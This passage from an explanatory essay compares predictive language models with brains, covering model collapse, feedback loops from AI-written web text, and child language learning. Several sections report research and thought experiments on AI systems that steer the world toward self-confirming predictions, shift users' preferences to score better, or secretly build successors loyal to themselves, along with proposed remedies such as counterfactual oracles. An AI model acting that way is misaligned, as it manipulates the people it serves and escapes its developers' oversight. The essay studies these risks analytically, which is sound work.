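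The gap between attendance and 20 halves each year because each forecast visitor adds half a real one. If each forecast visitor added 1.5 real ones, attendance would go from 10 to 25 to 47.5 and keep growing.

At the stable point the forecast is accurate, but half of the 20,000 visitors come because of it. The newspaper never tries to raise attendance. Each year it treats the latest figure as a fact about the fair and corrects its forecast, just as pretraining corrects a model's predictions to match a fixed text.

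Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, no matter how predictions influence the data, but warns that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. For example, if stallholders stayed at home whenever a fair's forecast attendance was below 5,000, and nobody visited a fair without stalls, a forecast of 0 would come true every year.

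Similar arithmetic applies to a model's writing habits. Bestvater and colleagues counted words that language models favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", on pages published since ChatGPT's release. The rate rose from 11.9 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26.0 in early 2026, and em dashes roughly doubled. Suppose people use one of these words once per 10,000 words, and each model writes it three times as often as it occurred in the model's training data. If a share w of the next model's data is machine-written, the word's rate r changes from one generation to the next by

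r_next = (1 − w) · 1 + w · 3r

The table starts with a first model that trained only on human text.

| Machine-written share of training data | First model's data | Second | Third | Fourth | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.28 | 1.29 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.88 | 2.16 | 3.00 |
| 40% | 1.00 | 1.80 | 2.76 | 3.91 | No limit |

If models wrote 10% of the training text, the human text would keep the word's rate close to its original level. Above a third, each generation would add more of the word than the human text could dilute. The constant threefold exaggeration is an invented figure, and in practice developers would notice a model that wrote "delve" in every sentence. But the example shows why it matters whether the true share is nearer Pew's estimate or Visokay's. The Pew counts are not evidence that this build-up has begun, because a single generation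 of models with these habits would also raise the counts.

### Model collapse

Training models only on earlier models' text could have much worse effects than an overused word. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write new text, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. The output deteriorated with each round, an effect they called model collapse. By the ninth round, a passage about medieval church building had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

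When models learn from the text of earlier models, rare words and facts disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of human text. The first model learns from a 1,000-word sample of that text, each later model learns from a 1,000-word sample of the previous model's output, and every model uses the word exactly as often as it occurred in its sample. The chance that the first sample lacks the word is 0.999^1000, or 37%. A model that never encountered the word will never write it, so no later model can recover it. After ten rounds, the probability that the word has disappeared is about 84%. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain many facts and phrases that occur only a few times.

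In the basic version of this experiment, each round's new data replaced the previous data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that if developers instead keep the original human text and add each new batch of machine-written text to it, any decline in performance stays within a limit rather than growing steadily. They proved this for a simple statistical model and found the same pattern in experiments with models that generate text, images and molecules.

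Estimating an average shows why. Suppose each batch has n measurements with variance σ², and each generation draws its batch around the previous generation's estimate. The expected squared error after G generations is

replacing the data: G · σ²/n

keeping all the data: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/G²) · σ²/n

When each new batch of data replaces the old one, its random error passes on in full. When the batch from generation G is added to the earlier data instead, it makes up 1/G of the total and moves the estimate by only 1/G of its error. After ten generations, the squared error has grown tenfold with replacement. With accumulation it has grown by a factor of 1.55, and that factor always stays below 1.65. Ten batches of real measurements would have cut the squared error to a tenth. Keeping the original data therefore prevents collapse, but it doesn't make machine-written text as useful as new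 human text.

The web is closer to the case where new text is added to old text, since most old pages remain and developers can keep archives from before 2023. Leading models also improved a great deal, for example on ARC-AGI-3, while the share of machine-written text was rising. Their improvement is weak evidence that such text is harmless, because filtering and reinforcement learning could have hidden some damage.

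Dolezal and colleagues looked for damage in the text itself. Sites that their detector classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were, measured by comparing numerical summaries of their text. They also scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. However, false statements and uniformity of style did not increase significantly in months with more AI text. A narrower range of ideas is consistent with collapse, in which rare things disappear first. It is hard to predict whether this narrowing will matter, partly because it is still unclear whether the degradation requires one line of models learning from its own output or also occurs when many different models contribute.

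Model-influenced text also varies in how much the next model can learn from it. If the blogger pastes in the advice about vinegar, the page contains only what the chatbot had already produced. The cook's review reports what happened when somebody followed the advice, so unlike the pasted copy, it may give the next model evidence that the advice was wrong.

### Does writing about AI change how AI behaves?

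A model learns from text about AI systems as well as text by them. If the text mostly describes AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown, a model continuing a text about an AI assistant may produce the same behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, mostly web text.

The researchers trained four versions that differed only in what the data contained about AI. One learned from ordinary text, and a second from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus a small share (about 1%) of invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. In one set the AI systems acted as their developers intended ("aligned" behaviour), and in the other they did not. Six existing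 models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, wrote these documents.

Tice and colleagues then gave each model 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 tested whether the effect extended to situations the documents did not cover. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

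| Training text | Situations like those in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The fall to 9% is large and carries over to situations the documents did not cover. The rise from 45% to 51% is much less convincing, because both figures are close to the 50% expected from random choice and the increase did not carry over. Removing discussion of AI reduced misaligned answers in both groups of questions, which suggests that ordinary text about AI pushes models somewhat towards such answers.

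Some of the effect survived further training. After identical instruction and preference training, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The model pretrained on documents about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one, so bad examples in pretraining do not reliably produce a worse assistant. Adding the documents only in an extra stage at the very end of pretraining worked nearly as well as including them throughout, with the finished assistant choosing the misaligned action 15.2% of the time rather than 13.2%. The documents also lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

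The test measures which of two options a small model selects, and gives little evidence about what a capable agent would do over a long task. Tice and colleagues also could not afford to repeat each training run, so they don't know how much the results would vary by chance.

The study also does not test the whole loop as it would naturally occur, where a chatbot deceives a user, a newspaper reports it, and a later model learns from the report. People probably wrote most of the ordinary text about AI, because the web pages came mainly from DCLM, which *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* dates to before 2023. Language models wrote the added documents, but researchers chose their subject and how each story ended. The results make it plausible that reports of a chatbot's deception would affect a later model, but nobody has traced the whole sequence.

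### Which model receives the feedback

Of the three questions, the one about influence can now clearly be answered yes between generations of models. Models write or edit a sizeable share of new web pages and help choose which pages other models learn from.

Feedback arrives late and usually reaches a different model. A sentence that a chatbot wrote in 2025 might enter a training set in 2026, when the chatbot may already have been replaced. Its successor may share none of its weights, and a rival company's model is just as likely to learn from the sentence. Kulveit and colleagues thought that for the loop to close, successive models would have to be similar enough for each to recognise its predecessors' actions as its own. This is harder because public web pages are rarely labelled with the model that wrote them. A model's text therefore usually affects what other models learn, unlike an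 animal's head turn, which changes what the animal itself sees next.

Pretraining gives a model no credit for influencing later text, although one of Kulveit and Hadshar's examples makes it look as if it does. In the example, a model finds a good way to explain a mathematical formula, and many people learn the explanation from ChatGPT and repeat it in papers and blogs. When the next model trains on those pages, any internal computation that produces the same explanation lowers its loss, so training strengthens that computation. Kulveit and Hadshar describe this as training selecting computations that succeeded in moving the world's text closer to their own output.

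But people selected the explanation, spreading it because they found it useful. The next model's training strengthens whatever predicts the pages, and it would do the same if a schoolteacher had invented the explanation instead of the chatbot. The first model learns nothing from the explanation's spread because its weights do not change. It is a separate question whether repeated cycles of this kind could still produce steering, meaning influence that a system learned because it lowers the loss.

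Developers can supply credit from outside by selecting text for its effect on later training. For example, a company could train a successor on each of several batches of synthetic text, compare the finished models, and keep the batch that produced the best one. It could do the same with text that people wrote.

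## Would a predictor that affects its data learn to make them easier to predict?

A predictor whose outputs change its data could lower its loss by predicting better or by making the data easier to predict. Kulveit and colleagues forecast in 2023 that language models would come to do both. They argued that if developers closed the loop between a model's outputs and its training, the model would develop a drive to change the world to fit its predictions, even if nobody tried to make it more like an agent. Kulveit and Hadshar had already called this idea speculative in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, and said it could happen without the model wanting anything.

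If the forecast is right, a language model with enough influence would resemble the brain as active inference describes it. Treating it as a mere tool for answering questions would also be risky, because it might tend to give answers that make the world more predictable.

### Several accurate forecasts of one bank run

Suppose a newspaper's AI publishes the chance that a bank's customers will rush to withdraw their money this week, and the customers trust it so completely that the published chance becomes the true one. Forecasts of 50% and 99% would both be accurate, but the expected surprisal would be 0.69 nats for the first and 0.06 for the second. It would also be 0.06 for a forecast of 1%, so a predictor that favoured certainty would favour a calm bank and a ruined one equally.

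Ordinary training adjusts each forecast towards the outcome that followed. If the AI keeps announcing a 50% chance of a run, a run follows about half the time, so the adjustments cancel out on average and the forecast stays at 50%, apart from random drift. A forecast of 99% would stay there for the same reason. Only a procedure that compared the total loss from announcing 50% with the total loss from announcing 99% would favour 99%.

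The second term of the gradient, which accounts for changes in the data, measures this comparison. At an announcement of 60%, the first term is zero because the forecast is accurate. The second is ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, so the loss would fall if the announcement rose. Training that leaves out the second term doesn't follow this slope.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a bank-run example in which customers follow the forecast less slavishly. If the newspaper announces p, the chance of a run is

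f(p) = p − 1.5 · (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

| Announced chance | True chance after the announcement | Expected surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.25 |

The first three forecasts are accurate. A newspaper that repeatedly corrected its forecast to match the latest results would end up at 10% if it started below 60%, and at 90% if it started above. A newspaper that instead chose the forecast with the lowest expected surprisal would announce 97%, which would cause a run almost every time and still overstate the risk.

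Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the announcement with the best expected score is almost never exactly accurate. For questions with two possible outcomes, a scoring rule can bring the best announcement as close to accurate as one likes, though it would still favour some accurate forecasts over others. No scoring rule can do this for three or more outcomes. Their safer alternative is to hold the outcome fixed while adjusting the prediction, as ordinary training does. The starting point then determines which accurate forecast the system settles on.

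Training of this kind can settle on a forecast that makes the outcome hard to predict. If the accurate forecasts were 10%, 30% and 50%, with 30% unstable as before, a newspaper that started at 40% would end up at 50%, the one of the three that makes the outcome least predictable.

### Oracles and self-confirming answers

AI safety researchers worried about this problem years before ChatGPT. They call an AI that only answers questions an "oracle". An oracle might be safer than an AI that pursues its own goals, but people still act on its answers. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, credit Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke (2017) with the example of a system that drives up the value of an asset it holds by publicly predicting a rise. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Hudson and colleagues make the general point that judging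 oracles by their accuracy gives them an incentive to make the world more predictable.

The forum post *Predicting perverse donors* gives two conditions for a purely predictive AI to push the world into a strange state. A far-fetched prediction must confirm itself more reliably than a mundane one, and the AI must be able to find it. The second condition matters a lot in practice, because a newspaper's AI that has only ever announced chances between 1% and 5% has no data about what announcing 99% would do.

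Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed a remedy called the counterfactual oracle. For example, a program might pick one day in ten at random, destroy that day's forecast before anyone reads it, and use only those days for training. Suppose the chance of a run is 2% when nobody has seen a forecast. On the training days, announcing 2% then has an expected surprisal of 0.10 nats and announcing 99% has 4.51, because an unread forecast can't affect the chance of a run. Training therefore no longer rewards causing one. The drawback is that on the other days the newspaper publishes the chance of a run if nobody saw the forecast, which may not be what its readers want to know.

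### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about whether a powerful prediction machine would produce self-fulfilling prophecies. In reply, John_Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) argued that learning algorithms have no special awareness of themselves. If the machine's data include information about itself, it will look for patterns in them as it would in data about anything else. He offered a prize for a clear explanation of how such a machine could go wrong.

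In the comments, Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the answer depends on the training data. If developers train the machine on a fixed set of situations and outcomes, its predictions cannot affect the outcomes, and Maxwell is right. But developers could also have it predict the real future and score it on what happens next, and they might think of this as the same kind of training. Finnveden argued that if the procedure tried random changes to the machine and kept whatever scored well, it would end up favouring predictions that bring about their own success. Maxwell replied that this sounded more like reinforcement learning, and Finnveden agreed that the line between the two kinds of training is blurry.

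Vanessa Kosoy described how the world could become more predictable without any such search. Her predictor names one of two outcomes at random, in proportion to how often it has seen each, much as a program draws a token from a language model's probabilities. Suppose it names the dish that will sell best at a café each week. When it names soup, soup sells best 99% of the time, and when it names stew, stew always does. If it starts by naming each dish half the time, soup will sell best in 49.5% of weeks. The predictor will then name soup slightly less often, so soup will sell best less often again. After 100 rounds of this, soup sells best 18% of the time, and after 500 rounds 0.3%, so the café's best seller has become almost perfectly predictable.

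Stew takes over because predictions of stew come true slightly more often than predictions of soup. Nothing in this process compares losses, so it does not count as steering, though an observer might struggle to tell the difference. It seems to be the kind of process Kulveit and Hadshar had in mind when they wrote that training would select for computations that pulled the world's text towards their own output.

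But the effect depends on the predictor having nearly complete control. Suppose customers read the prediction in only a quarter of weeks, and soup wins half the time in the others. Soup's share would then settle at 49.8%, which is almost no change. Human writing in a training set is like the weeks when nobody read the prediction, so as long as people still write most web pages, one prediction being slightly more self-fulfilling than another would have little effect.

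In the same discussion, Demski gave the example of a person who often asks the machine what they are going to do, and tends to do what it predicts. Their behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the regularities, and its predictions work even better as suggestions. Neither is trying to make the person predictable, but Demski thinks the two together amount to an optimiser. If the machine came to anticipate this process, it could immediately predict the behaviour that the process would eventually produce.

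### Experiments with an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues tested these ideas with small programs. They say an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the learner's score, and that training reveals the incentive if the learner would come to act on it with enough practice. In the bank example, the incentive to announce 99% is present from the start, but ordinary training does not reveal it.

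In the simplest test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average 0, so predicting 0 for both minimizes the error on the current step. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 on the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a program that always predicts 0 has an expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. A program that always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to its error on that number but has no error on the first, for a total of about 1.25. This benefit comes one step later and isn't part of the current step's error, so ordinary training pulls the second prediction back to 0.

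The researchers then added an outer loop, a slower process that selects among learners. They used population-based training, in which many copies of a program learn in parallel. At regular intervals, the procedure replaces the worst 20% of the copies with duplicates of the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as how fast each copy learns. A copy that happens to predict more than 0.5 scores well and spreads through the population. With the same measure of success, programs trained in the ordinary way almost never learned to steer, while those with an outer loop often did, especially when the population was large and selection was frequent.

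A second test was a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round, so a program that always cooperates averages 0 points per round and one that always defects averages −½. The researchers set the programs to maximize only their score in the current round, which should make them defect. With population-based training, many still cooperated.

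Q-learning, a standard learning method, failed this test without any outer loop. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Q-learning keeps an average of the reward that followed each action. Because the program usually repeats its last move, it mostly cooperates just after having cooperated, when rewards are higher, so its average reward for cooperating is about as high as for defecting. This resembles the error that Ortega and colleagues found in models that treat their own choices as evidence. A correlation can therefore give a learner an incentive to change its future, even though nobody designed it to consider the future.

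The third experiment was a simulated news service that predicts which type of article each user will click. Showing an article makes a user more interested in that type, and users who dislike what they get drift away. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, and the users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Programs trained this way had also changed their users more than other programs with the same accuracy, but only above about 60% accuracy, apparently because weaker programs were not yet good enough to exploit their effect on users.

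Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. When a learner makes its environment easier to predict, the next learner gets the benefit. In the first two tests, this reduced steering to nearly the ordinary level, although with ten learners and selection at every step, programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation.

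These experiments show that changing the training procedure can reveal an incentive to steer even when the objective stays the same. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice, because the programs were tiny, some with only one or two adjustable numbers, and the researchers built each environment so that steering would be advantageous.

### Predictors that work out their own influence

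A model might also steer without any training that rewards steering. Evan Hubinger and colleagues consider this possibility in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They treat a highly capable language model as a predictor of the world and ask what would happen if people used it to predict a future in which they read its answer.

Pretraining doesn't determine whether a model will account for the influence of its own predictions. Those predictions never affected its training text, so the model wasn't trained to account for their influence. The text also contained no cases in which its prediction should have influenced the world but didn't, so it wasn't trained to ignore that influence either. The text does contain people reasoning about how forecasts change events, and the model may apply that reasoning to itself.

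Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that people ask for the price of a share a year from now, and whose answer they use to trade. If the model takes this into account, it might look for a price that would come true once announced. It could predict a fall, which would cause a sell-off that lowers the price. Each investor who sees the forecast is better off selling, even if all of them would prefer that the price had risen. Hubinger and colleagues argue that even a predictor whose only goal is to get its current answer right has an incentive to choose a self-confirming answer that is stable and likely. A predictor that also aimed to get later answers right could choose early ones that make the later ones easier. They worry most that this would lead to highly predictable worlds, which are generally not good ones. For example, dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

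This argument assumes that the model tries to be accurate, as a person might try to win a bet. Hubinger and colleagues say they do not expect models in general to maximise accuracy, only that it is plausible for some to do so. A model that has only learned to continue text would answer a question about the share price by writing what a financial article would say. Nobody has shown that a language model searches for self-confirming answers to be right. The assistants people use are also no longer pure predictors, because reinforcement learning has explicitly rewarded their outputs for the results.

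A model could also make self-fulfilling prophecies without working out its influence in detail. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell's follow-up to his prize post, considers a predictor with only a rough outside view of itself. For example, it might have learned that a well-known forecasting machine is usually right, without recognising itself as that machine. It would then tend to predict whatever the machine had already forecast.

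### Could developers' choices act as an outer loop?

Developers train several versions of a model, compare them, release the best and often build the next one from it. This resembles population-based training with people doing the selecting. It could select for steering, depending on which version benefits when one of them makes the world easier to predict.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one version of the predictor steers. Steering raises its loss by 0.02 nats but makes later text 0.10 nats easier to predict. An ordinary version does not steer, and its loss would be 2.00 nats in a world without steering.

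| | Both versions tested on the same later text | Each version tested on its own users |
|---|---|---|
| Version that steers | 2.00 + 0.02 − 0.10 = 1.92 | 1.92 |
| Ordinary version | 2.00 − 0.10 = 1.90 | 2.00 |
| Version the developer keeps | Ordinary | The one that steers |

If one version makes text on the public web easier to predict, both versions benefit, so the one that sacrificed something to do so loses the comparison. Competing models benefit too, so the web works somewhat like context swapping. Developers also compare models largely on fixed sets of test questions, which no version can influence.

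Live tests are different because each version may have its own group of users. Cursor already compares new versions of its programming models with existing ones this way. Suppose one version nudged programmers towards more conventional code, which it then completed more successfully. They would accept more of its suggestions, and the developer would keep that version because it seemed better. Krueger and colleagues warn of the same problem wherever training relies on human feedback, because a system can improve its score by changing people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

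Choosing among versions of a language model could favor one that makes its users more predictable only if the test lasted long enough for users to change their habits, and the change was large enough to stand out from the many other differences between versions. The company would also be selecting for whatever it measures, such as accepted suggestions, so it might end up with a model that changes its users without making them more predictable. No published experiment seems to have tested whether developers' choices select for steering. Results from toy programs make it plausible, more so for companies that update models on live use than for those that pretrain a new one each year.

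### Designs meant to remove the incentive

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that predicts without acting. It would explain observations and answer questions about them, and they want it to help with research, including research on how to build more capable AI safely. To keep it from becoming an agent, they suggest giving it a fixed training objective that does not depend on its interactions with the real world, or restricting it to counterfactual queries.

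Fixing the objective makes the second gradient term zero by design. The system could announce that a bank run was 99% likely, and a run could follow, but the training updates would never include the announcement's effect on how predictable the week was. A counterfactual query asks for the chance of a run if nobody saw the answer. Armstrong and O'Rorke's oracle learned to answer this question from the days on which a program destroyed its forecast.

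Hubinger and colleagues had examined several such remedies and found problems with each. A model asked to imagine that people ignore its answer may infer that something odd has happened, since people rarely ignore a powerful predictor. Choosing at random when to ignore the answer helps, but if that outcome is unlikely, the model might infer that somebody rigged the draw. Even if nobody reads this model's answer, people may read the answers of other models that reason similarly, so its answer still helps predict what people will do. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the model probably has to predict only worlds without powerful AI, which rules out many of the questions people would want to ask.

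They also considered asking only about the past, which no answer can change. But a model that knows roughly when its developers built it might still distort its account of recent events to make sure they built it. Ideally, a predictor would never consider the effects of its own predictions, a property Hudson and colleagues call consequence-blindness. Hubinger and colleagues find this property hard to define, because an answer can affect whether it turns out to be true, through people who read it or other AIs that anticipate it, and can also change which questions people ask next.

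These objections mostly concern a system that already reasons about its own influence. Bengio's proposal aims to avoid training such a system, and a fixed objective does remove the kind of credit that Krueger and colleagues' outer loop supplied, but the system's forecasts can still influence events. Krueger and colleagues point out that hiding an incentive for a behaviour does not prevent the behaviour, which may still occur by accident. If a bank's customers panic at an honest forecast of 10%, they may cause a run that training did not encourage. Developers could also reintroduce an outer loop by comparing versions of a Scientist AI on how accurate their forecasts proved after publication.

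People could also build an agent around a predictor that has no incentive to steer outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* notes that predictive models can be used to steer outcomes, which raises the question of which outcomes they should be used to bring about. For example, someone who wanted to start a run on a rival's bank could ask the predictor which announcement would most reliably cause one, and then publish it. The predictor would only need to answer accurately, because the goal would come from the person.

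## Is acting on inputs the main difference, or do others matter as much?

Brains and language models differ in many ways besides the ability to act. People learn language from far fewer words, keep learning all their lives, have bodies to keep alive, and store memories differently. Acting would be the main difference if the others followed from it. We can check this by asking whether a learner could have each of these traits without controlling its inputs, or could control its inputs and still lack the trait.

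### A child's words and a model's tokens

Frank (2023) estimates in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* that children who hear a lot of talk hear about a million words a month, and those who hear little hear about a tenth of that. Reading can bring a twenty-year-old's total to around 400 million words. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek (2026) reports training its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens. The table divides that number by Frank's estimates.

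| Learner | Words so far | V4-Pro's tokens for each of those words |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little language | 6 million | 5,500,000 |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 550,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who hears little and doesn't read | 30 million | 1,100,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who hears a lot and reads a lot | 400 million | 82,500 |

These ratios count only language. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) warns that the comparison may mislead, because people encounter words in a rich setting while a model receives only the text. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than the largest models have through text.

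Frank suggests three explanations for children's efficiency at learning language: evolution prepared their brains, their senses connect words to things, and much of their language comes from conversations they take part in. Only the last requires the child to act. Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* puts more weight on activity, describing language learning as an active, ever-changing developmental process.

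The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, lets researchers test such explanations by limiting models to roughly as many words as a child receives. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) uses a figure of 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age twelve, and rounds this up to a limit of 100 million. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) keeps that limit and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

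A hundred million words are enough to learn a good deal of grammar. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries were about as good as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at preferring grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. The same entries did worse than people on tests of understanding and could not reliably learn a new task from a prompt, an ability that seems to need circuits which appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A child who has heard far fewer words can learn a new board game from an explanation of the rules.

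The 2025 round also tested whether interaction helps. In the organisers' example, a small model wrote the second half of a passage and a larger model corrected it. The small model then trained on the correction and learned to prefer it to its own version. It scored 37.3 on a measure that averages accuracy and similarity to human behaviour. A model of the same design that only read text scored 36.2, and the best text-only model, which had a different design and two training objectives, scored 43.5. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction is not yet as effective as plain pretraining on natural text. This is weak evidence about children, because the two models with the same design also followed different training schedules, and a program that corrects prose can't see what a child is pointing at, as a parent can.

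### Children learn words faster as they go

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, compares how much each learner gains from additional language. In his model, the odds that a child of age t says a particular word are

odds = (a constant for the child and the word) · t^κ

Age stands in for the amount of language the child has heard. If κ is 1, every hour of talk adds the same amount of evidence, and if κ is larger, later hours add more.

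Suppose a child has a 20% chance of saying "spoon" at 20 months. The chance at 22 months is 22% if κ is 1 and 41% if κ is 10.6. Frank fitted the model to vocabulary reports from the parents of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, and his estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. He then trained small GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and their κ values clustered around 1.

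Frank offers two main reasons for the acceleration. Children's memory and processing speed improve as they grow, and the language they already know helps them work out new words. Neither requires children to control what they hear, although Frank leaves open whether richer exchanges with caregivers contribute. The reports also cover only words children say, so κ partly measures pronunciation, which children learn by practising.

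Choosing what to learn could still explain part of the gap in data. In the antenna task, an ideal learner would need about 2,000 random antennas to match ten well-chosen ones. But few of a toddler's questions can rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so choosing probably saves much less data in ordinary language learning.

### Learning that continues

A brain's connections change throughout life, whereas developers normally fix a model's weights before release. This difference does not come from the ability to act, since someone who listens to the radio in bed can remember the news the next morning without having influenced the broadcast.

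A person can also act on their inputs but learn little from them. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could walk, hold a conversation and ask questions, so he had as much control over what he sensed as most people do. But he forgot new events within minutes and could add almost nothing to his knowledge of the world. He could still improve at a motor skill over several days, although he did not remember practising it.

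A deployed model has a similar problem, and developers mostly get around it with notes. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes large databases of these notes, stored as text files, and a program meant to insert the relevant ones into the model's input. According to the essay, the results are clumsy in many cases because the inserted notes are often irrelevant.

Writing new facts into the weights is difficult because the same weights store the old ones. Suppose a tiny network answers question A with w₁ + w₂ and question B with w₂ + w₃, and its weights are 1, 1 and 0. It correctly answers 2 to A, but it answers 1 to B, where the right answer is 0. If training uses only B, the weights move to 1, 0.5 and −0.5. The answer to B is now right, but the answer to A has fallen to 1.5. Researchers call this damage to old answers catastrophic forgetting. If training alternates between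 the two questions, the weights settle at 1.33, 0.67 and −0.67, and both answers are right.

Several groups worked in 2026 on teaching language models new facts by updating their weights. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trains models on twenty facts in sequence and tests whether they can still use the earlier ones after later updates. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports on Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology in which one language model writes articles, questions and sample answers about new events and another trains on them. The researchers tested it on invented events dated 2030 to 2035, so that the answers could not be in any model's original training data. Gemma 3, a Google model, answered 79% of the questions correctly after this training, compared with 54% after a rival method. The updated models were sometimes worse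 at exact numbers, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane, and looking these up still worked better. Nobody has yet run Synapse on a continuing stream of real news.

Even a continual learning method that worked perfectly would face a practical obstacle. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning in deployment is the loss of certification. People run benchmarks, safety reviews and integration tests on a specific set of weights before and after a model's release, and the results no longer apply once those weights change. If that is right, fixed weights are partly a choice developers make for safety and convenience. Cursor has shown that a company can update a model every few hours if it repeats the tests before each release.

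### A body to keep alive

Some researchers think the important difference is that living things can be harmed or die. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on being a living organism. On his account, the brain makes predictions mainly to regulate the body, and the most basic ones are about the body's internal state, such as its blood pressure and temperature. An organism's sensations matter to it because some of them mean that it is in danger.

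Pretraining does not weigh errors by their consequences. If a leaflet says "take 5 mg" and the model gave "5" a probability of 0.01, the surprisal is 4.61, the same as for "piano" in the sentence about the cat, even though a wrong dose could kill a patient. In animals, an error's effect on the body influences how much they learn from it. John Garcia and his colleagues showed in the 1960s that rats avoid a flavour after becoming ill just once after tasting it, even if the illness begins more than an hour later. Rats also learn this when an experimenter drips the liquid into their mouths, so the learning depends on the illness and not on having chosen to drink.

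Acting and having a body to keep alive are partly separate. An organism has to act to stay alive, if shivering and changes in heart rate count as actions, but a system can also act without being better or worse off afterwards, as a language model does when it edits a file.

One objection to giving bodily stakes so much weight is that Seth's argument is about consciousness, which he distinguishes from intelligence. Even if he is right that a language model feels nothing, it could still learn everything a person can about doses. Another objection is that training can make some errors matter more than others, even in a model without a body. Reinforcement learning can penalize a wrong dose more heavily than a mistake about furniture, though only if a developer thinks to set that penalty.

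Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, have a more basic objection. They would say that a robot that had to keep its battery charged and its motors cool could have stakes in the same sense as an animal. Opponents often answer with the philosopher John Searle's remark that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. But a simulated calculation is a real calculation, so the dispute is about whether caring about one's own survival is like rain or like calculation in this respect, which no experiment has settled so far.

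### Memory and reusable parts

Rao and colleagues' theory of active predictive coding treats action as part of how the brain predicts, but they also list two other things that current models lack. One is episodic memory, the memory of particular events. In their account, the hippocampus stores the day's important episodes and replays them during rest, both in their original form and in new combinations, so that the cortex can learn from them gradually. Replay helps the brain in the same way that alternating between questions A and B helped the tiny network.

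A model's closest equivalent is its context window, the text it can process at once. DeepSeek's V4 models can handle a million tokens, which is less than a month of speech for a child who hears a lot of it. Unlike a person, the model has every word in that window available, but beyond it the model has only its weights and whatever a program retrieves. Rao and colleagues also point out that models often miss information in the middle of a long text. They propose a memory that the model itself would write to, where prediction error would determine what is kept, and an offline "sleep" phase for learning from that memory.

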